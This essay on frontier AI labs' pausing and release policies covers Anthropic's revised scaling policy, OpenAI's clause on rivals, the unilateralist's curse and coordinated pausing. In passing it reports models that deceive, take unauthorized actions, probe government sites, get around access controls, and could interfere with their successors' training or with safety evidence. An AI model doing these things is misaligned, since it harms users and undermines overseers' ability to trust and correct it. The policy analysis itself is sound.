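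Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Anthropic dropped this promise in the third version of its policy, arguing that the danger depends on every company that builds frontier models. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

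Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends stronger safeguards for the industry as a whole. For models that could automate its own research, it promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

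Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic was originally worried about. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing then.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also report Anthropic's view that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a candid report will cause less outcry than a broken promise would have.

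### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a narrower provision. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It still has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information that backs this up.

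Rivals' conduct can also affect a release even if OpenAI doesn't use this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI doesn't apply any of the clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could make the group more lenient without any announcement.

### Each lab can cite the others

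Critics object that every lab can use this reasoning at once. Suppose five labs have similar models that criminals could use to break into small companies. The first release would lead to 1,000 break-ins a year. Most criminals need only one such model, so each further release would add just 20. Each lab can truthfully say that if the other four go ahead, its own model will make little difference. All five release, and there are 1,080 break-ins a year, when there would have been none if all five had waited.

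OpenAI's rule about staying ahead of the rival limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the rival's safeguards stop 60% of attacks, OpenAI could lower its own from 95% to 61%, and a third lab with the same rule could do the same. No lab following the rule would have weaker safeguards than the weakest rival, but all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven of them had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. Governments can also point to each other as a reason not to slow down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

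The argument is weaker for most release decisions than for long pauses, because reviewers who object to a launch often ask for a delay of days or weeks. A lab eight weeks ahead of its closest rival can review a model for another four weeks without losing its lead.

The argument that waiting does little good when rivals release anyway applies only to dangers that rivals' models would also create. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its deception and unauthorized actions. Releasing it would have harmed OpenAI's own users, and another company's release would not have made that harm unavoidable.

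### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each take an action that would affect everyone, but each may misjudge whether it would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own judgement, one overly optimistic person is enough to make it happen. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will make this mistake.

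If n labs each have an independent probability p of judging a dangerous model safe, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five labs that each make this mistake 10% of the time, that probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To bring it down to 10%, each lab would have to cut its error rate to about 2%. The industry is what Sah and Stiglitz, writing about organizations, called a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, even if every lab requires unanimous approval internally.

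| What the five labs do | Chance that at least one releases a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Each misjudges it 10% of the time | 41% |
| One lab cuts its error rate to 1% | 35% |
| One lab cuts its error rate to 1% and shares its findings, which halves the other labs' rate to 5% | 19% |
| All five cut their error rate to 1% | 5% |

The fall from 41% to 35% may understate how much one lab's wider review helps, because this measure treats a release by one lab as being as bad as a release by all five. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of labs that release such a model, the careful lab prevents 18% of the expected harm, because the average number of dangerous releases falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

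In this invented example, the lab does more good by sharing its findings than by improving its own decision. A lab that holds a model back over a fault should therefore tell its rivals what it found and how to test for it, unless the details would help attackers. If it announces only the delay, they learn very little.

A lab's reviewers should also ask whether other labs have held back similar models. Suppose one in ten models of a new kind is dangerous, and each lab judges such models correctly 90% of the time, whether they are dangerous or safe. A lab that judges its own model safe should put the chance of danger at about 1%. If it learns that another lab independently judged a very similar model dangerous, the chance rises to 10%. If two other labs did, it rises to 50%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg likewise recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgements before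 acting alone.

In practice, a rival's delay is weaker evidence than this. The rival may be short of computing power, or its model may be disappointing, and outsiders can't easily tell such delays from ones made for safety. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some internet users wondered whether labs would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

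The 41% figure also assumes that the labs make independent mistakes about similar models. If all five rely on the same misleading test, the chance that any of them releases a dangerous model could be as low as 10%, but if one did, all five would. Fear of losing customers could also raise every lab's error rate, which the formula with a fixed p leaves out.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

After the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. Most of its research and product work continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

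OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even after the pause, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later ones.

The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. 刘 reports that its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up.

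We can use these figures to estimate roughly what a two-week delay costs. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was growing by about $1 billion each quarter. If all of that growth depended on new models, and every later model also came out two weeks late, OpenAI would lose about $150 million a quarter, or roughly 2% of its revenue. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

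Judging whether Astra was Critical took four weeks, but in early September there was little sign that the delay had reduced demand for the model. About a week after its release, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan so that it had enough computing power for existing ones, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

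OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25. It stopped training and testing its latest models and using them internally with tools, but kept ChatGPT and the public API running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also decided not to restart one of the affected training runs and planned a new one with more alignment work, so it would have to pay for much of that training twice. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

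### Whether rivals raced ahead

Anthropic's reasoning assumes that competitors will keep going while a careful company stops. That seemed at first to be happening in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest safety report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own models.

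Each company had its own reasons to pause, so neither pause clearly caused the other. But neither company took advantage of its rival's trouble by training at full speed throughout. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) thought the two now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave.

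A pause can also help a company compete by keeping researchers who might quit if they thought their employer was reckless. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Its heads of safety systems and ethics had both recently left.

### Calls for shared limits

After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build a system that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours.

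On September 6, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce common safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. Until those standards exist, he hopes labs will often slow down voluntarily. In his view, the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful models to protect people from other AI systems.

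Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company could coordinate a slowdown with other labs, but some might refuse. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected the greater focus on safety to have a downside, but thought it was worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

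A lab gives up less by calling for limits on everyone than by accepting one alone. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can support audits and still dislike a particular bill, but shared limits will be hard to enforce if nobody outside the labs can check whether they comply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

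*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four ways for labs to stop together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- The labs agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests every participating lab's models, and all the labs pause if any model fails.
- The law requires labs to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

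Public pressure has little effect on a lab that doesn't mind criticism. An agreement binds only the labs that sign it, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on. Anthropic said it wanted a mechanism that was both verifiable and "lawful".

The single auditor would fix the unilateralist's curse but could stop all five labs needlessly. If each of five safe models had an independent 10% chance of failing by mistake, the chance that at least one would fail and stop every lab would be 41%. The auditor could avoid most of these false alarms by repeating a failed test with a different method. If the second test also had a 10% error rate and its errors were independent of the first, the chance of a needless pause would fall to 5%. But a dangerous model would then have two chances to pass, so the second test would need to be good at catching dangerous models.

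Only a legal requirement would bind an American lab that refuses to cooperate. It wouldn't bind a Chinese lab, which is why Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a priority.

### Risk from models that stay inside

Holding a model back protects outside users, but the lab's own staff may keep using it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Anthropic warns in its policy that models used widely inside AI companies could interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

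Labs also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios. A lab that withholds such a model loses sales, but it can still use the model to speed up its research, so it keeps much of its technical lead. Anthropic's argument about falling behind is therefore much stronger against a pause in training than against a delayed release.

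If a lab never becomes confident enough to release such a model, it might keep using the model internally for a long time. Only employees and any outsiders the lab lets in could then notice its faults.

Both companies have some rules for internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before staff can make large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Since August 7, OpenAI has also required monitoring whenever anyone uses Astra with tools. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. But the model can do a great deal of work in 30 days, and the promise doesn't require staff to stop using it in the meantime.

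When reviewers stop a release, they should also decide what the lab's own staff can still use the model for. For example, a model held back because it gets around access controls shouldn't keep writing the company's security software.
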